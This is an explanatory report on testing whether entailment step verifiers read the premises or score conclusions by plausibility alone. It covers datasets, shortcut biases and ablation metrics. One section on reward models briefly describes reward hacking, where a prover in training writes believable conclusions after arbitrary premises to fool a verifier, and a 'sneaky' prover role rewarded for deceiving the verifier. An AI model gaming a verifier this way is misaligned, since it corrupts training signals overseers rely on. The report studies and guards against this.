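# Testing whether an entailment step verifier reads the premises

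## What a step verifier is asked to judge

An entailment step verifier is a language model that judges single inferences. It takes one or more premises and a conclusion in ordinary English and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Researchers build these verifiers to check arguments written by other language models, which often reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In a premise-ablation test, the tester removes or changes the premises, keeps the conclusion the same, and checks whether the verifier's score changes as it should.

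### Steps, trees and entailment

A step is an inference from premises to a single conclusion. When the conclusion of one step serves as a premise of another, the steps form an entailment tree. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first large set of these trees, EntailmentBank, which explains the answers to 1,840 grade-school science questions. The leaves of each tree are facts taken as given, the root is the answer written as a statement, and the nodes in between are intermediate conclusions. EntailmentBank contains 5,881 steps, typically with two premises each.

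*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) gives a small tree with two steps. In the first, metal is sometimes magnetic and a belt buckle is made of metal, so a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic. In the second, a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic and a magnet will stick to magnetic metals, so a magnet will stick to a belt buckle. A verifier scores each step on its own. When it scores the second step, it takes "a belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" as given, even if the argument for it is weak.

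"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. The usual definition comes from a competition in which programs had to recognise entailment between short texts. Its organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that one text entails another if people would typically infer the second from the first, using common background knowledge. The inference need only be very probable. For example, one of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers marked this pair as an entailment, although he could in principle have survived until 1994.

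A later wording, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats, is that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that this allows inferences unrelated to what the text states. For example, anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer "I am reading something right now". They therefore require that the reader draw the inference from what the text states. Without that requirement, a conclusion that everybody already accepts would follow from almost any text.

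They also separate inferring from believing. One may properly infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of green cheese" without believing either sentence. *BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) applies the same idea, calling a step valid if a person would reasonably conclude that the hypothesis is true, supposing that the premises were true. This report uses "entailment" in that sense from here on, and adds Korman and colleagues' condition that the premises must be what supports the hypothesis.

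### Entailer's two scores

Entailer, the system behind the belt-buckle tree, answers multiple-choice science questions by trying to prove each option. It first turns the option into a statement, the hypothesis $H$. A single language model then does three jobs:

- it writes a set of premises $P$ that might entail $H$;
- it gives any one statement a direct score, $s_d$, for whether that statement is true;
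- it gives the step as a whole an entailment score, $s_e$, for whether $P$ entails $H$, independent of whether the premises are true.

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from the probabilities the model assigns to outputting "true" and "false". For the hypothesis that a paperclip is made of metal, the model wrote two premises: a paperclip is made of steel, and steel is a metal. The first premise got a direct score of 0.995, and the step from the premises to the hypothesis got an entailment score of 0.998.

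A prover is a model that writes steps, and a step verifier is a model that scores them. Entailer uses one model for both, and the entailment score is that model's output as a verifier. Plausibility here means how likely a conclusion seems when read without its premises, and the conclusion's direct score is a fair measure of it.

To score a one-step proof, Entailer multiplies the direct scores of the premises by the entailment score:

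$$s_r(H) = s_d(p_1) \times \dots \times s_d(p_n) \times s_e(P \vdash H)$$

where $P \vdash H$ stands for the step from $P$ to $H$. The system samples several sets of premises and keeps the one with the highest product. It then compares that product with the direct score of $H$ and takes the larger of the two as the overall score. In a deeper tree, the overall score of each premise replaces its direct score, so a good proof low down in the tree can raise the score of everything above it. The answer whose hypothesis ends up with the highest score wins.

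The product makes sense only if its factors measure different things. If the entailment score merely copied the direct score of the conclusion, every candidate proof of a given hypothesis would have the same last factor, and the ranking would depend only on how true the premises looked. "Water is wet" and "Paris is in France" would then rank high as a proof that a magnet sticks to a belt buckle. No proof could score higher than the conclusion's direct score either, because a product of numbers no greater than 1 cannot exceed its last factor.

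Separating false premises from faulty inferences also has a practical use, because someone correcting a bad argument has to know whether to fix a fact or an inference. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions, out of 500, on which Entailer's proof led to a wrong answer although its direct score had picked the right one. They attributed 33% of these errors to false beliefs, 47% to faulty reasoning and the rest to flawed questions. In one proof, desert plants grow closer together because a shortage of water forces them to. The inference is fine, but the premise is false. Another proof concluded that new leaves begin to grow during the fall, from the premises that old leaves begin to fall then and that new leaves begin to grow. That inference is faulty because neither premise places the new growth in the fall.

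In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) make a similar distinction using different terms. They call a step valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, grounded if every premise comes from the source text or an earlier conclusion, and sound if it is both valid and grounded. In this report, a step verifier judges only validity.

### The armor example

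Entailer was unsure whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but it was confident that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Clark and colleagues use the same case to explain BaRDa, a dataset of 3,000 steps that carries separate labels for the truth of each statement and the validity of each step. The original step runs:

- armor is made of metal;
- metal conducts electricity;
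- so armor conducts electricity.

Replacing "metal conducts electricity" with "metal conducts heat" leaves every sentence in the step true, including the conclusion. But the step is now invalid, because the premises no longer mention electricity. A verifier that reads the premises must lower its score, while one that judges only whether the conclusion is plausible need not, because the conclusion hasn't changed.

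An example with invented numbers shows the effect on Entailer's formula. Suppose the two premises of the original step have direct scores of 0.95 and 0.98, and the step has an entailment score of 0.97. The proof then scores about 0.90, well above a direct score of, say, 0.60 for the conclusion. The premise about heat is as true as the one about electricity, so it also gets 0.98, and only the entailment score can distinguish the two proofs. If that score drops to 0.05, the new proof scores about 0.05 and the system falls back on the direct score of 0.60. If it stays at 0.97, the worthless proof gets the same score as the good one.

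Clark and colleagues give further variants. Four of the steps together cover every combination of a true or false conclusion with a valid or invalid inference.

| Premises | Conclusion | Conclusion true? | Step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | Armor conducts electricity | Yes | Yes |
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts heat | Armor conducts electricity | Yes | No |
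| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts water | Armor conducts water | No | Yes |
| Armor is made of metal; metal conducts electricity | Armor conducts water | No | No |

Plausibility cannot separate the two steps that end in "armor conducts electricity", or the two that end in "armor conducts water".

Clark and colleagues label the step about heat invalid. There is some case for accepting it, since anybody who knows that metal conducts electricity can reach the conclusion from "armor is made of metal" alone, and the 2005 definition allows common background knowledge. Korman and colleagues also accept that "there are Algerians in Paris" entails "there are Algerians in France", which holds only for a reader who knows where Paris is. But the missing fact in the armor step is the premise that the tester removed. If a verifier may put it back, removing a well-known premise can never make a step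 invalid, and the verifier has nothing left to check.

Where to draw the line is a matter of degree, and people draw it differently. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) compared two earlier collections of steps with their own. Annotators of the earlier collections had only brief instructions, while annotators of the new one worked through more than 30 conditions and scored each step from 1 to 5. Pairs of annotators agreed 70% and 61% of the time on the earlier collections and 79% on the new one. Because even careful annotators with detailed instructions disagree on about one step in five, a clear case like the armor step is very useful.

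The question is whether a verifier's score depends on the premises, or whether the verifier would give the conclusion alone nearly the same score. There is reason to suspect the latter. Clark and colleagues had noticed in earlier work that models tend to assume a step is valid when all of its statements are true. Sadeddine and Suchanek report that their own verifier, which combines a logical solver with a language model, accepted this step: all professional tennis players are athletes, Djokovic is an athlete, so Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The same reasoning would make any sprinter a professional tennis player. Sadeddine and Suchanek think the language model had probably learned during training that Djokovic plays tennis. This is a guess about a single error, and confirming it would take a controlled change to the premises.

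### What depends on the score

A verifier's score often decides which proof steps are kept, so a verifier that ignores the premises can do more harm than it would if it only graded finished arguments. In Yang, Deng and Chen's *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022), a prover proposes steps towards a given hypothesis and a separate verifier scores each one. A search then looks for the tree with the best overall score, treating each tree as only as strong as its weakest step.

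Yang and colleagues added the verifier because earlier provers that were given the hypothesis tended to produce invalid steps to reach it, while provers that were not given it produced valid steps that didn't help prove it. The new system gives the prover the hypothesis and uses the verifier to catch invalid steps. On a version of EntailmentBank with irrelevant facts mixed in, the system raised the share of correct proofs from the previous best of 27.7% to 33.3%.

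A verifier that scored plausibility would fail at this job. The invented steps are the ones that lead to the target, and in EntailmentBank the target is the correct answer to a science question, so the target will usually sound right. Bad candidates are also common. Of about 1,000 steps that Weir and colleagues collected from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, only 27% met their standard for a sufficient argument. They explain that wrongly accepting a step does more damage than wrongly rejecting one, because the search then wastes effort on a branch that proves nothing and the error spreads through the tree.

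The verifier's score matters more when it is used to train the prover. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each output and learns to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. A process reward model supplies these rewards for each step of a solution. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models are themselves trained, so they can be biased and open to reward hacking, in which the model under training finds outputs that score well without being good. This problem could arise with step verifiers, since *LeanPRM* (2026) presents verifiers that label every step of a natural-language mathematical proof and proposes them as reward models for training provers.

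Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define two properties a verifier would need to be safe in that role. Completeness means that it gives all of the prover's correct solutions a score of 1. Soundness means that it gives every solution with a wrong answer a score of 0, no matter who wrote the solution or how deceptive it is. Their training game includes a "sneaky" role that earns its reward by convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The definitions concern final answers to grade-school mathematics problems, but they extend to steps with little change, so a sound step verifier would give every invalid step a score of 0. A verifier that scores plausibility breaks that rule whenever an invalid step has a believable conclusion. A prover in training could then earn its reward by writing believable conclusions after arbitrary premises.

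### From small classifiers to prompted models

The verifier of Yang and colleagues is a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model by present standards, while Entailer has 11 billion parameters. Other researchers train no verifier and instead ask a general-purpose language model whether the conclusion follows. Larger models do not always score higher. Weir and colleagues scored verifiers on a 100-point scale that penalises false acceptances more than false rejections. On steps from science questions, GPT-4 with their full instructions scored 59, and a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on GPT-4's judgments scored 66. These results are from 2024, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was.

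Sadeddine and Suchanek found both a small trained classifier and a prompted 8-billion-parameter model "too generous". In one test, they took steps from EntailmentBank and made about half of them invalid by replacing a premise or the conclusion with an irrelevant sentence. The prompted model accepted 98% of the valid steps, but 40% of the steps it accepted were invalid.

Both kinds of verifier remain in use. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) describes a system that scores how well the cited evidence supports each claim about a speaker's emotions, and accepts the claim if the score is at least 0.5. The researchers tested a small trained classifier and a prompted multimodal model as scorers on 56 claim-evidence pairs. Each agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, and the researchers kept the classifier because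 it saves a call to the larger model. Such agreement is the usual test of whether a verifier works, but it doesn't show whether either scorer used the evidence. If the well-supported claims in a sample are the ones that sound likely, a scorer that ignores the evidence will also agree with the human labels.

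## How a verifier comes to score the conclusion alone

A trained verifier learns from steps that people have labelled valid or invalid, and training strengthens whatever helps it predict those labels. If the conclusion alone predicts the label well, a verifier can do well in training without using the premises. The conclusion's wording may predict the label, and its truth may too, if true conclusions mostly carry one label and false conclusions the other. A language model can also learn to rely on the conclusion alone during pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text, before it is trained on labelled steps.

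### Wording patterns in the training data

Most training data for entailment pairs a premise with a hypothesis, which serves as the conclusion. The best-known collection, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers were shown a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). A later collection, MNLI, used the same method with premises from more varied sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone calls. A step verifier only has to distinguish entailment from the other two labels.

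In 2018, two groups of researchers trained classifiers on the conclusions alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did this for ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). They compared each classifier with a rule that gives every pair the most common label. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each got right on the test set, or on the development set for MNLI.

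| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Conclusion-only model | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the conclusions | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | People wrote the conclusions | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | A program converted other data | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | A program converted other data | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A program converted other data | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| SciTail | People labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
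| JOCI | People labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | People labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The conclusion-only model beat the simple rule on six of the ten datasets, and on SNLI it doubled the rule's accuracy.

The clues differed between datasets. In FN+, a program had made the non-entailments by swapping one word for a bad paraphrase, which often broke the grammar. In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the conclusions the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, many conclusions have the form "X was sentient". The model could predict the label from knowledge about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, and this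 knowledge would help on any dataset.

In SNLI the clues are mostly single words. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67% of SNLI right without the premises. The words that gave the labels away reflect how people write such sentences quickly:

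- For entailments, workers made the caption vaguer. A dog became an animal, a guitar an instrument and a beach "outdoors".
- For neutral sentences, they added a detail that the caption left open, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because".
- For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", or said that the person in the photo was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity.

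About half of the conclusions with five words or fewer were entailments, and half of those with twelve or more were neutral, so length was a clue too. The instructions may have encouraged some of these clues. Their example of an entailment described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

Each of these sentences is a valid example on its own, but some of their phrases appear under only one label. "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a caption about a boy in a pool. However, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports that the word pair "nobody is" appears 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in a contradiction. A model trained on this data can learn to label such sentences without using the caption. Deleting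 the give-away examples doesn't necessarily help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels.

### Conclusions written by language models

Classifiers stronger than those of 2018 extract more from the same conclusions. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), a conclusion-only model scored up to 61.7% on MNLI. The data has also changed, because researchers now often have language models write it.

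Using language models to write the training examples can make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Models that saw only the conclusion then scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The language models repeated phrases far more than people do. GPT-4's training set of about 134,000 pairs contains "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict the premise. In each of the three datasets, a classifier that looked for only ten words could label more than 60% of the pairs correctly.

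Checking whether the labels were correct would not have caught this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 of GPT-4's pairs and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for the human-written SNLI, although the labels were far easier to guess from GPT-4's conclusions alone.

Newer language models can reproduce the pattern. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 write two sets of new conclusions, and volunteers checked the labels. For the first set, the models followed MNLI's instructions and saw examples from it. For the second, the instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. A conclusion-only classifier got 65.5% right on the first set and 41.9% on the second, where guessing would get about 33%. It got 54.3% on MNLI itself, so labels were easier to predict from the conclusions in the imitation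 than in the original. The second set has only 148 items, but the difference suggests that much depends on what the writer is told to avoid.

Other recent datasets look cleaner. Elazar and colleagues found that on WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model wrote together, conclusion-only models beat always guessing the most common label by only 7.4 points. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that models without the premises scored between 21 and 29 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while random guessing would score 33. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used general-purpose models that were not trained on the dataset's conclusions and labels, so they could not have learned which words go with which label. Without a premise, they may also answer "neutral" nearly every time, which would produce a low score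 whatever clues the conclusions contain.

### Diagnosing a dataset and diagnosing a verifier

A conclusion-only model is separate from the verifier, and its accuracy measures how well a dataset's labels can be predicted from the conclusions alone. A verifier trained on the same data also received the premises and may have learned to use them.

Early work blurred this distinction. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy pairs, which their conclusion-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the conclusion, but the hard pairs might also be harder for a model that reads both sentences.

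*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) answers with a thought experiment in which a person is taught a task from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher hides the relevant context, the person has to cheat to get the answers right, but if the context is visible, the same person may still learn to do the task properly.

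They then tested a finished model on SNLI pairs with rewritten premises. They picked pairs that a conclusion-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and changed each premise so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the conclusion was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox through a lush green field. In the new one, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that had learned to label this conclusion a contradiction regardless of the premise would get the new pair wrong.

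Their RoBERTa model, trained on ordinary SNLI, did much better than that. It was right on 76% to 90% of the edited pairs for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. The important edits for a step verifier are those that remove support from an entailed conclusion, and the model failed on about a quarter of these. So it did read the premises, but not reliably enough for a verifier that has to reject bad steps.

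Elazar and colleagues tested more models and found that whether a model uses its whole input depends on the data. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example and counted how often the model changed its answer. On MNLI, one model changed its answer only 47% of the time, and the best did so 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, models trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97% of the time, even though the dataset looks worse than MNLI when models see only part of the input, with scores as high as 98.5%. Where part of the input revealed little about the answer, models trained on the full input were mostly sensitive to the replacement.

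A developer therefore needs both kinds of test. Training a conclusion-only model shows whether the data contained a shortcut, and changing the premises given to the finished verifier shows whether it uses that shortcut. Hiding the premises from the finished verifier is a less clean test. Elazar and colleagues explain that a model trained on complete inputs may behave oddly on an incomplete one for reasons unrelated to which parts of the input it normally uses.

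### Negative examples from wrong answers

The conclusion can predict the label even in a dataset where no individual word does. This is probably true of the training data for Entailer's entailment score, because of where its invalid steps came from.

Tafjord and colleagues broke the EntailmentBank trees for 1,313 training questions into 4,175 single steps. All of these steps are valid, and because they lead towards correct answers, their conclusions are almost always true. Training on these steps alone would not teach a model to reject any step.

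To get invalid steps, Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of Entailer write a one-step proof for each of the three wrong answers to every question. Crowd workers annotated 3,673 of these proofs, judging separately whether each premise was true and whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. They reached a majority verdict on 3,391 of the inferences.

Not all of these steps are invalid. One of the proofs runs: a rabbit is an animal, animals have six legs, so a rabbit has six legs. The conclusion does follow, and the fault lies in the second premise. The instructions told workers to accept such inferences, using the example of a proof that dogs can fly because animals can. Tafjord and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,391 steps the workers judged valid. The design of the data gives roughly this picture:

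| | Valid step | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|
| True conclusion | 4,175 steps from EntailmentBank | Almost none |
| False conclusion | Some of the 3,391 added steps | The rest of the added steps |

The armor step with the premise about heat belongs in the nearly empty cell. Because the data has so few steps of this kind, a verifier trained on it would hardly ever have had to reject a step with a true conclusion, and the rule "if the conclusion is true, accept the step" would have led to almost no errors in training.

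This is an inference from how the researchers built the data. They did not train a conclusion-only model on it, and the strength of the pattern depends on the missing figure. Let $v$ be the share of the added steps that are valid. A verifier that accepted a step exactly when its conclusion was true would be right on this fraction of the data:

$$\frac{4175 + (1 - v) \times 3391}{7566}$$

If a fifth of the added steps were valid, the shortcut would be right 91% of the time, against 64% for accepting everything. If half were valid, both rules would be right 78% of the time, so a verifier would gain nothing by rejecting every false conclusion. It could still safely accept every true one.

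Entailer's training also made the shortcut easy to learn. The same network learned to give direct scores by training on about 9,000 true premises from EntailmentBank and 7,013 more that the crowd workers had labelled, so it was already learning to judge whether a statement is true, which is all the shortcut requires. Some of its training inputs also included the exam question and the proposed answer, which would make a wrong answer easier to spot.

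The closest measurement is on SciTail, whose conclusions also come from science questions. On its test set, the conclusion-only model of Poliak and colleagues scored 6.5 points higher than always guessing the most common label, though they did not establish why. The pattern would also fit the tendency Clark and colleagues noticed to accept any step whose statements are all true. Developers can avoid the pattern by changing the premises of valid steps to make them invalid while keeping the conclusions, so that the same conclusion appears under both labels.

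### Knowledge from pretraining

Better training data would not remove the problem entirely, because a language model has already learned many true statements from its pretraining text. When prompted to judge whether a premise entails one of those statements, the model may answer from memory instead of using the premise.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this attestation bias. A model is more likely to predict entailment when its training text seems to attest the conclusion, whatever the premise. One example in the paper pairs the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" with the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas. The premise doesn't entail the conclusion, but a model trained on text about Bush's career may still predict that it does.

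Their experiment separates this bias from the quirks of entailment datasets. They asked each model whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown, and separately whether a premise entailed it. Two of the three models, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four worked examples, too few to teach a model that "nobody" signals contradiction. All three models were still about twice as likely to wrongly report an entailment when they had labelled the conclusion true. McKenna and colleagues suspect that the same effect contributed to the conclusion-only results of 2018, which would mean those results reflect knowledge as well as wording.

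Ordinary test sets can hide the bias. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the other way round. A model that scores only the conclusion will get both directions right if it recognises the second sentence as a known fact but not the first.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and argues that the bias does harm only when the model does not already treat the premise as true, because with a true premise, the truth of the conclusion will usually match the correct label. This reasoning is sound when the conclusion is false, since a true premise cannot strictly entail a false conclusion. But a true premise and a true conclusion may be unrelated, as the armor step shows. The claim is statistical and concerns typical pairs, so it does not hold against a prover that puts true but irrelevant premises in front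 of a true conclusion.

Results from 2026 suggest that wording and knowledge both still affect prompted models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from premises and conclusions and measured how much of their original performance eight language models kept. All eight kept more on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its clues, even though none of the models could have seen the items before. A prompted verifier can thus benefit from telltale wording without being trained on the dataset. Models also performed well on damaged inputs from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark without such wording, because they could answer many of the questions from prior medical knowledge.

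A verifier can know a fact without having memorised a test item. For the four models with public weights, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared items whose premises appear in a large public body of pretraining text with items whose premises do not, and found no sign that exposure helped the models cope with damaged inputs. Removing leaked test questions would therefore not stop a verifier from recognising that metal conducts electricity.

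As Poliak and colleagues recount, Glickman, Dagan and Koppel proposed in 2005 that a premise entails a conclusion only if it makes the conclusion more probable. They regarded this definition as relevant only for conclusions that are not already facts about the world, which excludes "Paris is the capital of France". If a model already gives a conclusion a probability of 1, no premise can raise it, so a good premise has the same effect as a useless one. Many conclusions in science questions are of this kind, so a verifier has to judge how well the premises support statements it would accept without them.

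## How the test is built and scored

The result of a premise-ablation test depends heavily on which steps the tester uses, who labels the altered steps and how the tester summarises the scores.

### Building the pairs

The tester works in five stages:

1. Score a set of valid steps and keep those that the verifier accepts.
2. Delete, replace or edit the premises of each step, and leave the conclusion word for word as it was.
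3. Have someone decide afresh whether the conclusion follows from the altered premises.
4. Score the altered steps with the same model, prompt and threshold.
5. Compare each altered step with its own original.

The closest published procedure is the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test by Elazar and colleagues, which replaces each premise with a random one and leaves out examples that the model originally labelled neutral. A random premise usually has nothing to do with the conclusion, so "neutral" becomes the right answer, and a model that had already answered "neutral" would have no reason to change its answer. A test of a step verifier starts from accepted steps for the same reason. If the verifier rejects a step even with its proper premises, a second rejection with replaced premises doesn't show whether it reads them.

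Keeping only accepted steps favours lucky scores. A prompted model that samples its answers might give the same step 0.55 on one run and 0.45 on the next, so some steps that barely passed will fail the second time even if nothing has changed. Scoring the unaltered steps again shows how many would have failed anyway.

The conclusion must stay the same when the premises change, so that its plausibility stays constant. If its wording changed too, the verifier might give a lower score only because the new wording sounds less likely.

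Relabelling the altered steps matters because the new premises sometimes still support the conclusion. When Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises, one of them wrote each new premise to produce a particular label, and the other labelled the pair without seeing the old or intended label. On the SNLI pairs, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

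Elazar and colleagues used random replacement and checked 50 altered examples per dataset by hand. On MNLI and two other entailment datasets, the model's original answer was wrong for all 50 altered examples, as the test requires. On SNLI, "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of them, so the researchers dropped SNLI. Its annotators assume, where possible, that both sentences describe the same person. A premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts a conclusion about a person walking over rough ground with a big bag, although random replacement was meant to produce an unrelated pair.

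That error would not matter in a test of a step verifier, because the verifier should reject both contradicted and unrelated conclusions. The test goes wrong when an altered premise still entails the conclusion, because the verifier is then right to accept the step.

### Score gap and retained acceptance

Let $s(P, c)$ be the step score for conclusion $c$ with premises $P$, and let $P'$ be the altered premises. The score gap is

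$$g = s(P, c) - s(P', c)$$

If the change made the step invalid and the gap is still close to 0, the premises had little effect on the score.

Retained acceptance concerns the verifier's decisions. Let $t$ be the acceptance threshold, and let $A$ be the set of steps that the verifier accepted in their original form and that the change should have made invalid. Then

$$R = \frac{\text{number of steps in } A \text{ with } s(P', c) \ge t}{\text{number of steps in } A}$$

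Retained acceptance ranges from 0, when the verifier rejects every altered step, to 1, when it accepts them all. The measure is useless for a verifier that rejects almost everything, because $A$ is then nearly empty.

Elazar and colleagues report the share of answers that changed, which is 100% minus retained acceptance. On RTE, an entailment dataset with only two labels, their fine-tuned models changed between 97% and 100% of their answers, so retained acceptance was 3% or less.

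The score gap and retained acceptance can lead to different conclusions. With a threshold of 0.5, a step whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.55 has a large gap but still passes, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 has a small gap but fails. Retained acceptance matters more if a search uses the score only to decide which steps to keep, but the gap also matters if the score is used as a training reward.

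Comparing scores in pairs prevents averages from hiding the worst cases. A verifier whose score falls by 0.45 on every step has the same average gap as one whose score falls by 0.9 on half the steps and not at all on the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore plotted the model's confidence in the original label before each edit against its confidence afterwards. In one of their two sets of examples, confidence fell for most, but the model stayed highly confident in the original labels of a small cluster even though the edits had made those labels wrong.

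### Why gaps near 1 need log-odds

A fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is a gap of only 0.02. Yet the probability that the verifier assigns to the step being invalid has tripled, from 1% to 3%. Log-odds make such changes visible. The odds of a score $s$ are $s/(1-s)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

In log-odds, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.97 becomes 3.48, a fall of about 1.1. A fall from 0.60 to 0.58 is the same size in probability but only 0.08 in log-odds. This matters because verifiers often give good steps scores very close to 1, as when Entailer gave 0.998 to its step about the paperclip.

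Statisticians call a difference like this the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a patient who may have flu. If a cough doubles the odds of flu, the weight of evidence from the cough is log 2. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, apply the idea to one part of a loan applicant's record when the lender already knows the rest. In their example, details of the applicant's revolving credit raise the probability of default from 10% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and adds 0.81 to the log-odds. The log-odds gap for a step has the same form. The verifier already has the conclusion, and the premises are the new information.

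Sudjianto and Burakov warn that leaving information unobserved differs from blanking the field. Their probability "without" the credit details averages over the details of otherwise similar applicants, whereas a zero in the field would describe one particular kind of applicant. For a step, the equivalent would be to average over the premises a prover might offer for the same conclusion. Neither a blank premise nor a single random replacement does this. Using several replacements per step at least makes the result depend less on one odd choice, and Elazar and colleagues used five.

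With several replacements, the result also depends on whether the tester averages before or after converting to log-odds. If two altered versions have log-odds of 0 and 4, the average of the log-odds is 2. Averaging the two probabilities and then converting gives 1.05. This second method fits Sudjianto and Burakov's definition.

Log-odds have the opposite fault at the very top of the scale, where they exaggerate small differences. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a log-odds gap of 2.3, although hardly any threshold in use would separate the two scores. A score rounded to 1.00 has infinite log-odds. The log-odds gap is therefore best reported with the plain gap and retained acceptance.

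### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A verifier accepts 180 valid steps. Before the test, raters who saw only the conclusions rated 100 plausible and 80 implausible. The tester then replaces the premises of every step with those of an unrelated step, and the verifier still accepts 63 of the steps.

| Conclusion | Accepted with original premises | Still accepted after the swap | Retained acceptance |
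|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Implausible | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All | 180 | 63 | 35% |

The overall retained acceptance of 35% shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The threshold may be too low, or the verifier may be erratic. If the cause were unrelated to the conclusions, retained acceptance would be about 35% in both groups, but it is 55% in one and 10% in the other. The tester chose the replacement premises in the same way for both groups, so the difference must come from the conclusions. Their plausibility is the most likely explanation, provided the groups are similar in other respects, such as length and topic.

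The verifier makes some use of the premises. It accepted all 80 implausible conclusions with their proper premises and rejected 72 of them with swapped premises. When a conclusion was not plausible on its own, the verdict usually depended on the premises.

The verifier may even give the premises equal weight in both groups. Suppose steps with plausible conclusions start at 0.99 and steps with implausible ones at 0.80, and the swap lowers the log-odds by 2 in each case. The scores become 0.93 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts every plausible conclusion and rejects every implausible one because the plausible ones started with higher scores, even though the log-odds gap is the same. Reporting the gap separately for each group would distinguish this verifier from one that barely uses the premises when the conclusion is plausible.

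A sample of 180 steps leaves considerable uncertainty. The usual 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is

$$0.35 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{180}}$$

or about 28% to 42%. For the difference of 45 percentage points between the groups, the interval runs from about 33 to 57 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the split.

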